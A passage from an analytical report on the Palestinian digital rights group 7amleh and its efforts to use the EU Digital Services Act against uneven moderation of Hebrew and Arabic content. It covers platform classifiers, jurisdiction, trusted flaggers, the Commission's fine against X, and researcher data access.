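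The 8% comes from the dataset in *Offensive Hebrew Corpus and Detection using BERT*, for which Hamad, Jarrar and colleagues used 55 keywords to collect 15,881 Hebrew tweets from December 2020 and January 2021. Human annotators labelled 1,200 of them offensive. Nadim Nashif, 7amleh's director, co-wrote the paper, but it does not say that the Violence Indicator uses its data or models. The best classifier reached only 68% accuracy on these tweets, which suggests the task is hard. The violent share was surely higher than 8% during the war, so 3.9 million is a pessimistic figure. It also leaves out violent posts the classifier missed or 7amleh never collected.

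To prove uneven enforcement, 7amleh would have to show that platforms remove comparable posts in Hebrew and Arabic at different rates. Its index does not report removal rates, so even a perfect count of violent Hebrew posts would not be enough. If users wrote a million violent posts in Hebrew and 100,000 in Arabic, and a platform removed 20% of each, it would leave up 800,000 Hebrew posts and 80,000 Arabic ones while treating both languages the same.

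7amleh has the tools to test whether platforms enforce their rules evenly in Hebrew and Arabic. It launched an Arabic version of the indicator in July 2024 (7amleh, 2024) and has since introduced another monitoring tool that covers both languages. It could draw a random sample of flagged posts in each language, have bilingual reviewers identify those that break the same rule, report them all and compare how many the platforms remove in each language.

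### What platforms can detect in Hebrew

The evidence about platforms' software is more useful to 7amleh than the totals. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy hired by Meta, found that the company lacked working Hebrew classifiers for hate speech and violent content and therefore under-enforced its rules in Hebrew. Salahat and Qadi write that Meta said in 2022 it was working on them. Meta acknowledged in October 2023 that its Hebrew classifier for hostile Instagram comments was less effective than it should have been because it did not have enough data, according to internal documents that 7amleh cites from the Wall Street Journal.

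In the same month, Meta made its filters much stricter for comments from Palestinians, so the two problems pushed enforcement in opposite directions. This is 7amleh's best evidence of uneven moderation, but it concerns one company's software and does not show how Meta's human moderators handled Hebrew posts that users reported. It also does not show that the Commission caused the difference, since Meta's trouble with Hebrew began before the Act applied to the company.

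7amleh also compared hashtags. Instagram blocked the Arabic name of Hamas's attack on the first day but left up the Hebrew name of Israel's military operation. These are poor equivalents because Meta bans Hamas but not the Israeli army. The Hebrew hashtag for "Erase Gaza", which 7amleh found still active on Instagram, is a better example because it is hard to read as anything but a call for destruction.

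The evidence on X is thinner. 7amleh wrote in November 2023 that the volume of harmful posts there was "likely due to the company's lack of a Hebrew classifier". It cited no internal document, and X's general tolerance of abuse could explain some of the volume. 7amleh had a better opinion of TikTok, which had removed a significant portion of the Hebrew content that civil society groups reported. Telegram refused 7amleh's appeals to take down channels that called for genocide and circulated Palestinians' addresses.

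Meta's moderation may have weakened since then. Salahat and Qadi reported that the company would limit its automated filters to "high-severity" violations. They expected this to leave more violent Hebrew content online, but could not yet measure the effect.

### Reports and paid pages in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, 7or documented 908 violations through case reports, of which 47.2% were incitement and 39% hate speech, according to 7amleh's *Quarterly Report January* (2026). All 261 cases on X involved violent content.

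The total fell to 727 in the second quarter, with 286 cases of incitement and 252 of hate speech, according to 7amleh's *Quarterly Report April* (2026). Nearly all of the fall came in June, when 7or recorded 114 cases after more than 300 each in April and May. 7amleh says users may simply have reported less. The breakdown by platform is unreliable because it adds up to 812 and repeats the first quarter's exact figures for Instagram, Facebook and TikTok. Neither report gives the number of Hebrew cases or the number of posts that came from the EU or reached users there.

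7amleh's newest accusation concerns Meta's monetisation programmes, which let pages earn money from their content. The organisation's *Weekly Update April* (2026) summarises research that found Meta had allowed pages promoting settler violence, extremist incitement and illegal settlements to profit, even though some of the content was ineligible under Meta's own policies. The summary does not give the number of pages or the sums involved.

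If the finding is right, it fits the Act better than another count of posts would, because the rules on systemic risk cover how Meta runs its service, including which pages it allows to earn money. 7amleh would still have to show an effect in the EU. An advertising case that Qadi describes comes closer to doing so. From March 2025 Meta carried at least 117 advertisements asking for donations towards Israeli military equipment, which were shown at least 76,000 times in the EU and the United Kingdom. Meta removed them after the Guardian and the campaign group Ekō contacted it. However, asking for donations towards drones is not the same as inciting violence against civilians.

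### A Hebrew post, read in Paris

A man in Tel Aviv posts in Hebrew on X, telling his followers to burn down a named Palestinian village with its people inside. A Palestinian student in Paris sees the post and reports it.

X offers its service in the EU, so the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to it wherever a post's author lives. Only EU law or a member state's law can make the post illegal content, so it does not matter whether Israeli law forbids it. A call to kill villagers because they are Palestinian fits the kind of incitement that every member state must criminalise. Jurisdiction is the difficulty, because EU law requires states to cover incitement when the person is on their territory or the material is hosted there, and national laws differ on posts written and hosted abroad. The student would do well to name the French law she relies on.

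Anyone can send X a notice, including 7amleh's staff in Haifa. If X ignores it, a student in France can also complain to the French Digital Services Coordinator because she uses the service there, but a villager in the West Bank does not have that right. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that organisations outside the EU may represent users, but Article 86 of the Act requires the representative to be a non-profit body constituted under a member state's law, so 7amleh would probably need a European partner.

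The Act does not oblige X to delete the post worldwide. If X only hides it in France, the author's followers in Israel and the West Bank can still read it, and the villagers are no safer. X would have to apply its own rules to remove the post there, so protection from the danger 7amleh fears most depends more on company policy than on European law.

Domínguez de Olazábal points out that the Act does not exclude risks that originate outside the EU if they affect people inside it. A single post like this is not a systemic risk, but such posts could qualify if X's recommendation system spread them widely among European users, or if a failure to moderate Hebrew exposed Palestinians in Europe to threats. To make that case, 7amleh would need to know how many people in the EU saw the posts. Salahat and Qadi counted 187 million interactions in 2024 but did not separate them by country.

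Incitement written in the EU would be the easiest case to bring. Domínguez de Olazábal says it persists and that attempts to report it under the Act have not led to satisfactory responses. She gives no figures or examples.

### Languages missing from the reports

Article 42 requires very large platforms to report on their moderators' linguistic expertise and the accuracy of their automated moderation. Haj Taleb (2026), in *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic*, notes that the breakdown covers only the official languages of member states. It therefore excludes Hebrew and Arabic. Platforms may publish figures for these languages voluntarily, but they can comply with this requirement without disclosing whether any of their moderators read Hebrew.

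The omission does not excuse a platform from dealing with illegal Hebrew posts. The duty to consider linguistic aspects in risk assessments is not limited to official languages, and the Commission can ask a company about its Hebrew moderation.

Haj Taleb proposes extending the reporting duties to other widely used languages, starting with Arabic, which about five million people in the EU speak. A threshold based on the number of users would probably exclude Hebrew. Regulators would then see how well platforms moderate Arabic but be unable to compare it with how they moderate Hebrew. A rule that also took account of risk during a conflict would suit 7amleh's purposes better.

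### Speech in Israel

The Act protects people in the EU. It gives the Commission no mandate to supervise political debate among Israelis, however ugly, and most of the Hebrew posts in 7amleh's totals were probably written in Israel for Israeli readers. 7amleh itself has complained, in the context of artificial intelligence, that EU safeguards "largely stop at its borders". If Brussels pressed X to delete Israeli posts worldwide, Domínguez de Olazábal's objection to such deletions of Palestinian posts would apply equally.

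This is a strong answer to any demand that the EU clean up Hebrew social media, but a weaker one to a demand for even enforcement, because Gaza is outside the EU too. If the Commission expects platforms to act on material from Gaza because Europeans can see it, the same reasoning covers a Hebrew call to burn a village that appears on a phone in Paris.

Applying the same rules to Arabic and Hebrew could still lead to more enforcement in one language than the other. Far more people in the EU read Arabic than Hebrew, so an Arabic post is more likely to create a risk there. Hamas is on the EU's terrorist list, which makes its propaganda relatively easy for moderators to recognise, while a threat from an ordinary Israeli user must be judged individually. A fair comparison would therefore exclude posts linked to Hamas and compare threats by ordinary users in both languages that had reached similar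 numbers of people in the EU.

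## 7amleh's requests to EU institutions and the response

7amleh put its requests to the EU in two position papers. The first, by Domínguez de Olazábal (April 2024), ends with recommendations for the Commission, national regulators and platforms. 7amleh published the second, shorter paper in July 2025 with RNW Media (2025), a Dutch organisation that supports independent media. There is no evidence that an EU institution adopted any recommendation because 7amleh made it. But the Act already contained some of what 7amleh wanted, and the Commission has since taken a few steps that could help the organisation, though it took them for other reasons.

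### Who can use the Act's procedures

7amleh works from Haifa, and the Act reserves several procedures for people or organisations in the EU.

| Route | Who may use it | 7amleh's position |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and public consultations | Anyone | Open |
| Evidence for a Commission investigation | Anyone may offer it, and the Commission may interview any person or body that consents | Open, but with no right to see the case file |
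| Complaint to a Digital Services Coordinator | Users located in that member state, or a body acting for them | Needs a user in the EU |
| Representing users | Non-profit bodies constituted under a member state's law | Probably needs a European partner |
| Trusted flagger status | Bodies established in a member state | Needs a European office or partner |
| Publicly accessible platform data | Independent researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Possible |
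| Non-public platform data | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation and approved by a coordinator | Easiest through a university |

Domínguez de Olazábal correctly wrote that a complainant does not need EU nationality, since the rules depend on the user's location. Her claim that organisations outside the EU may represent users could also be right in some countries, because Article 86 does not rule out other forms of representation under national law.

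A coordinator that receives a complaint assesses it and may pass it to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. For Meta, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland. But only the Commission can enforce the duties on systemic risk, so a complaint that X neglects Hebrew across its whole service would eventually have to reach the Commission.

### Lobbying without a known complaint

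Complaints by users in the EU would be useful to 7amleh, and it has gathered material for them. Its *2025 Annual Report* describes a campaign to document the censorship of Palestinian voices within the EU. 7amleh collected testimonies about removed posts, suspended accounts and "shadow-banning", the practice of hiding users' posts without telling them.

Still, 7amleh's *2026 Mid-Year Report* (2026) lists no complaint under the Act and no response to a Commission consultation among its activities from January to June. The report covers only highlights, so it may have left out such filings. In May, 7amleh held its first meeting with partners in Brussels on how to use lawsuits against technology companies, so legal action may follow.

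7amleh has put more effort into events and meetings. On 2 December 2025 it held its second annual European conference in Brussels, with a discussion of the Act and the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to shape what companies do elsewhere. In its press release, 7amleh (2025) named one member of the European Parliament among the speakers, Marc Botenga, who talked about deregulation and militarisation, but did not identify anyone from the Commission. The conference ended with a general call for stronger accountability and for EU institutions to keep Palestinian experiences "central" to their discussions. This call is much vaguer than the position papers and hard for an official to act on.

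In June 2026, 7amleh met members of the European Parliament from three political groups to arrange briefings on Palestinian digital rights. Its clearest success in the Parliament had come in March, when a senior member of the foreign affairs committee asked 7amleh's questions at a session on trade. Those questions were about exports of artificial intelligence, not the Act.

7amleh has sometimes got faster results by contacting companies directly. In January 2026 TikTok restored the account of the Gaza journalist Bisan Odeh on the day 7amleh raised the case. A complaint through a coordinator could hardly have worked that quickly, but help that a policy team gives voluntarily does not entitle other users to the same treatment.

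### Conflict as a systemic risk

Domínguez de Olazábal's most ambitious request was for platforms and regulators to treat spillover from conflicts such as the one in Israel and Palestine as a systemic risk. She also wanted risk assessments to cover people who do not use a platform but suffer from what others post there.

The Act already allows part of this. It lists risks by type of harm, so a platform can assess how a war increases illegal hate speech or leads the platform to remove lawful posts. However, the assessment has to concern risks in the EU. It could cover a Palestinian in Brussels who has no X account and whose address someone posts on X, but it would not have to cover a family in Gaza in the same position.

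The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators and the Commission, published its first annual report on systemic risks in November 2025. Eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* lists the main areas, which include terrorist content, hate speech, freedom of expression and non-discrimination. These areas could cover both of 7amleh's complaints, the removals and the Hebrew incitement, but the list does not show that the Board considered the Gaza war or moderation in Arabic or Hebrew. 7amleh would need that detail to count the report as progress.

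Even a clear instruction to assess conflicts might achieve little if companies can choose what to leave out. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, which users later used to make sexualised images of children. X had also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If X can miss these risks, it could easily overlook threats in a language that few Europeans read.

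Domínguez de Olazábal also asked the Commission to consult digital rights groups from outside the EU regularly, not only in a crisis. The Act permits regular consultation of such groups but does not require it. Her paper linked to a letter from the DSA Human Rights Alliance, a coalition that wants the Act's enforcers to take account of people beyond Europe. Breton had invited the signatories of the October 2023 letter to a roundtable, but that was a single event during a crisis. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, who now oversees the Act, wrote in *Parliamentary question* that the Commission had "engaged with experts and civil society organisations" as part of its enforcement. This is much less than a regular forum for groups like 7amleh.

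### Trusted flaggers

Domínguez de Olazábal asked the national coordinators to watch for applicants who might misuse the IHRA definition or the fight against terrorism, to consider groups that know the Palestinian context, and to investigate flaggers accused of causing censorship.

The Act already provides for the investigations. A coordinator must revoke a flagger's status if it finds that the flagger no longer meets the conditions, and it may investigate this based on information from a third party. 7amleh can therefore send a coordinator evidence of bad notices now, even though it is based outside the EU, in Haifa. It could look for that evidence in the reports that flaggers must publish at least once a year on the notices they sent and what platforms did about them.

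The other two requests depend more on coordinators' discretion. The Act does not require applicants to be independent of governments, but it expects them to report content diligently and objectively. A coordinator could reasonably refuse a group that reports lawful criticism of Israel as hate speech, whichever definition of antisemitism the group prefers. A Palestinian organisation with an office in the EU could apply on the same terms.

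### Removal requests from states

7amleh became more demanding about government removal requests. In 2024 Domínguez de Olazábal asked platforms to include voluntary requests from governments' internet referral units in their transparency reports. A year later, 7amleh and RNW Media wanted the EU to make platforms report all "state-issued content moderation requests". According to leaked internal data they cited, Meta had removed over 90,000 posts in response to Israeli requests.

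Article 15 requires platforms to publish the number of orders they receive from member states' authorities. Israel is not a member state, and its Cyber Unit sends requests under the companies' own rules, so Meta can comply without disclosing any of them. The EU would probably have to amend the Act to close this gap permanently. In the meantime, the Commission could ask Meta for the figures in a formal request for information, though it has not publicly said that it has done so.

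7amleh and RNW Media also wanted the EU to investigate whether platforms such as Meta comply with "disproportionate takedown requests" against Palestinian content. The Commission would have grounds to investigate, because Meta must respect users' fundamental rights when it applies its terms and must assess how its moderation affects freedom of expression. The Commission would need examples of posts that people in the EU wrote or could no longer read. The testimonies 7amleh collected in 2025 might include some, if someone could trace the removals to a state request.

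The commitments the European Commission has obtained from Meta concern users' rights. In October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings about how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 it made Meta's commitments on both points legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The announcement does not mention requests from states.

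These commitments could still help the people 7amleh represents. They should make it easier for users in the EU to appeal when their posts are removed and to report threats written in Hebrew. 7amleh has complained about Meta's appeals process for years, but so have many others, and nothing links the Commission's findings to 7amleh's work.

The 2025 paper describes the Act as obliging very large platforms to act swiftly against "illegal content and disinformation". This is a weakness because it treats the two alike, which 7amleh and the other signatories had criticised Breton for doing in October 2023.

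### The case against X

The proceedings against X were initially the closest to 7amleh's concerns. The Commission opened them on 18 December 2023 after studying X's risk report, its transparency report and its answers to the October request about illegal content and disinformation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal hoped the outcome would reveal more about some of the problems she had described.

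The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, three days after 7amleh's conference. It based the amount on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The timing was a coincidence, since the Commission had already set out its three objections to X in preliminary findings in July 2024.

According to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026), the decision to fine X covers deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. The deceptive design was X's blue checkmark, which misled users about whether an account was verified. None of the three issues involves hate speech or the removal of lawful posts.

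eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that the part of the case about illegal content continued after the fine. In January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation into Grok and extended the 2023 investigation to cover how X manages the risks of its recommender systems, which choose the posts users see, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). By early December 2026, almost three years after the case began, the Commission appears to have made no finding on illegal content, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the result of the Grok investigation.

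This delay hurts 7amleh's cause more than the fine helps it. A decision on illegal content might have shown how the Commission judges X's moderation of hate speech, and whether it considers languages other than those of the member states. Incitement in a foreign war is highly contested, and Vergnolle asks what one can expect for more contested content if regulators cannot enforce the Act even against child sexual abuse material.

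### Data for researchers

The fine may still help 7amleh because of the finding on data. X's charges and restrictions had disrupted the collection of posts for the Violence Indicator. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan under which X will give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and remove the ban on scraping (collecting posts automatically) from the terms that apply to them. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to implement the plan, so the deadline is in January 2027.

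The Board had advised that the plan as a whole was insufficient, mainly because of X's audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points. 7amleh would also have to show that its research helps to explain systemic risks in the EU. A study of how many Hebrew posts written in Israel reach European users could meet that requirement, but a plain count of such posts probably would not.

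7amleh and RNW Media had asked the EU to implement Article 40, the Act's provision on data access, promptly and to include data on moderation in war zones. The Commission adopted detailed rules on non-public data in July 2025, the same month as the paper, and they took effect at the end of October. The Commission had consulted on a draft in late 2024, so the paper came too late to have prompted the rules.

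Under these rules, researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, which checks their independence, data security and the project's purpose before sending the platform a request. The rules mention archives of moderated content among the data researchers might request. This matters to 7amleh because the Commission's public database does not contain the removed posts. With such an archive, a university working with 7amleh could check how many deleted Arabic posts were lawful.

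There is no special provision for war zones, and the research must again concern risks in the EU. Platforms can also ask the coordinator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, though Domínguez de Olazábal had urged them not to. If they do, they must propose another way to provide the data, and the coordinator decides.

### Access to the risk reports

Domínguez de Olazábal wanted civil society to have "full or meaningful access" to platforms' risk assessments. In a similar Austrian case, a journalist asked the Commission for X's first risk report in September 2023. The Commission refused, arguing that it could presume disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and, it later added, the Commission's own investigation. X eventually published a redacted version.

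In the *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found maladministration. She reasoned that because the Act requires platforms to publish these reports, the Commission could not presume that everything in them was confidential and should have examined the report itself. She also rejected the Commission's argument that the wish to scrutinise X's compliance was a private interest, pointing to the serious violations of fundamental rights that large platforms can enable.

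The Ombudsman's reasoning would support 7amleh if it wanted to know whether X had assessed the war or its own Hebrew moderation. The practical gain is small so far, because the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to release a document and the Commission has already rejected her recommendation. Only EU citizens and people or organisations based in the EU have the right to request EU documents, so 7amleh would again do better with a European partner.

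### The Commission's claim of neutrality

The Commission came closest to answering the charge of uneven enforcement in January 2026, in a written reply to the European Parliament. Virkkunen (2026) wrote in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* that the Commission would act on any suspected infringement "regardless of the political views expressed by users". She added that the Act protects people against over-removal and that users' appeals had already led platforms to restore millions of pieces of content.

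This is a better statement of principle than anything Breton wrote in October 2023, and the restored posts are a real benefit of the Act. They also show that platforms had wrongly removed a great deal. Virkkunen did not break the figure down by language or subject, so it is unclear whether Arabic speakers recover their posts as often as others do. A promise to ignore users' politics also does not establish whether the Commission puts as much effort into Hebrew incitement as into Arabic.

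She also pointed to the European Media Freedom Act. Since August 2025, it has required large platforms to give media providers reasons and 24 hours to reply before restricting their content under the platforms' own terms. This could protect a European broadcaster reporting from Gaza, but probably not a freelance journalist there, because a provider has to come under media regulation or recognised editorial standards in a member state.

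### Opposition from Washington

While 7amleh was asking the Commission for fairer enforcement of the Act, American politicians were attacking the Commission for enforcing it at all. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) called the Act a "censorship tool" that European regulators use to target political speech and change platforms' rules worldwide. The committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) alleged a decade-long "global censorship campaign" that infringes on Americans' speech.

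Part of this resembles Domínguez de Olazábal's argument that pressure from Brussels leads companies to remove lawful posts far beyond Europe. But the committee wants the EU to stop pressing American companies, while 7amleh wants the EU to investigate Meta, open up platforms' data and take Hebrew incitement seriously. Weaker enforcement would leave that incitement online and make it harder for Palestinians to challenge removals. The committee's principle would also cover Israel, since the Cyber Unit's requests come from a foreign government and can lead companies to remove posts in the United States.

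The committee used subpoenas to obtain thousands of internal company documents and communications with the Commission. If these include messages from October 2023, they could still help 7amleh establish whether Breton's letters influenced Meta's decisions that month, which it has not been able to do so far.

In September 2026 the US government asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X and Musk, who want the court to annul the decision fining X. Its grounds are narrower. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects to the Commission's reach over American companies and to its treatment of Musk and his other businesses as part of the "provider" of X. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that the Commission was enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case", as quoted in Cook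 and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

The court could rule on those objections without deciding whether the Act censors anyone. The result would still matter to 7amleh, because if the judges annul the whole decision, the Commission would lose the ruling that X's promise of free access rests on, although X would still have to give researchers data.
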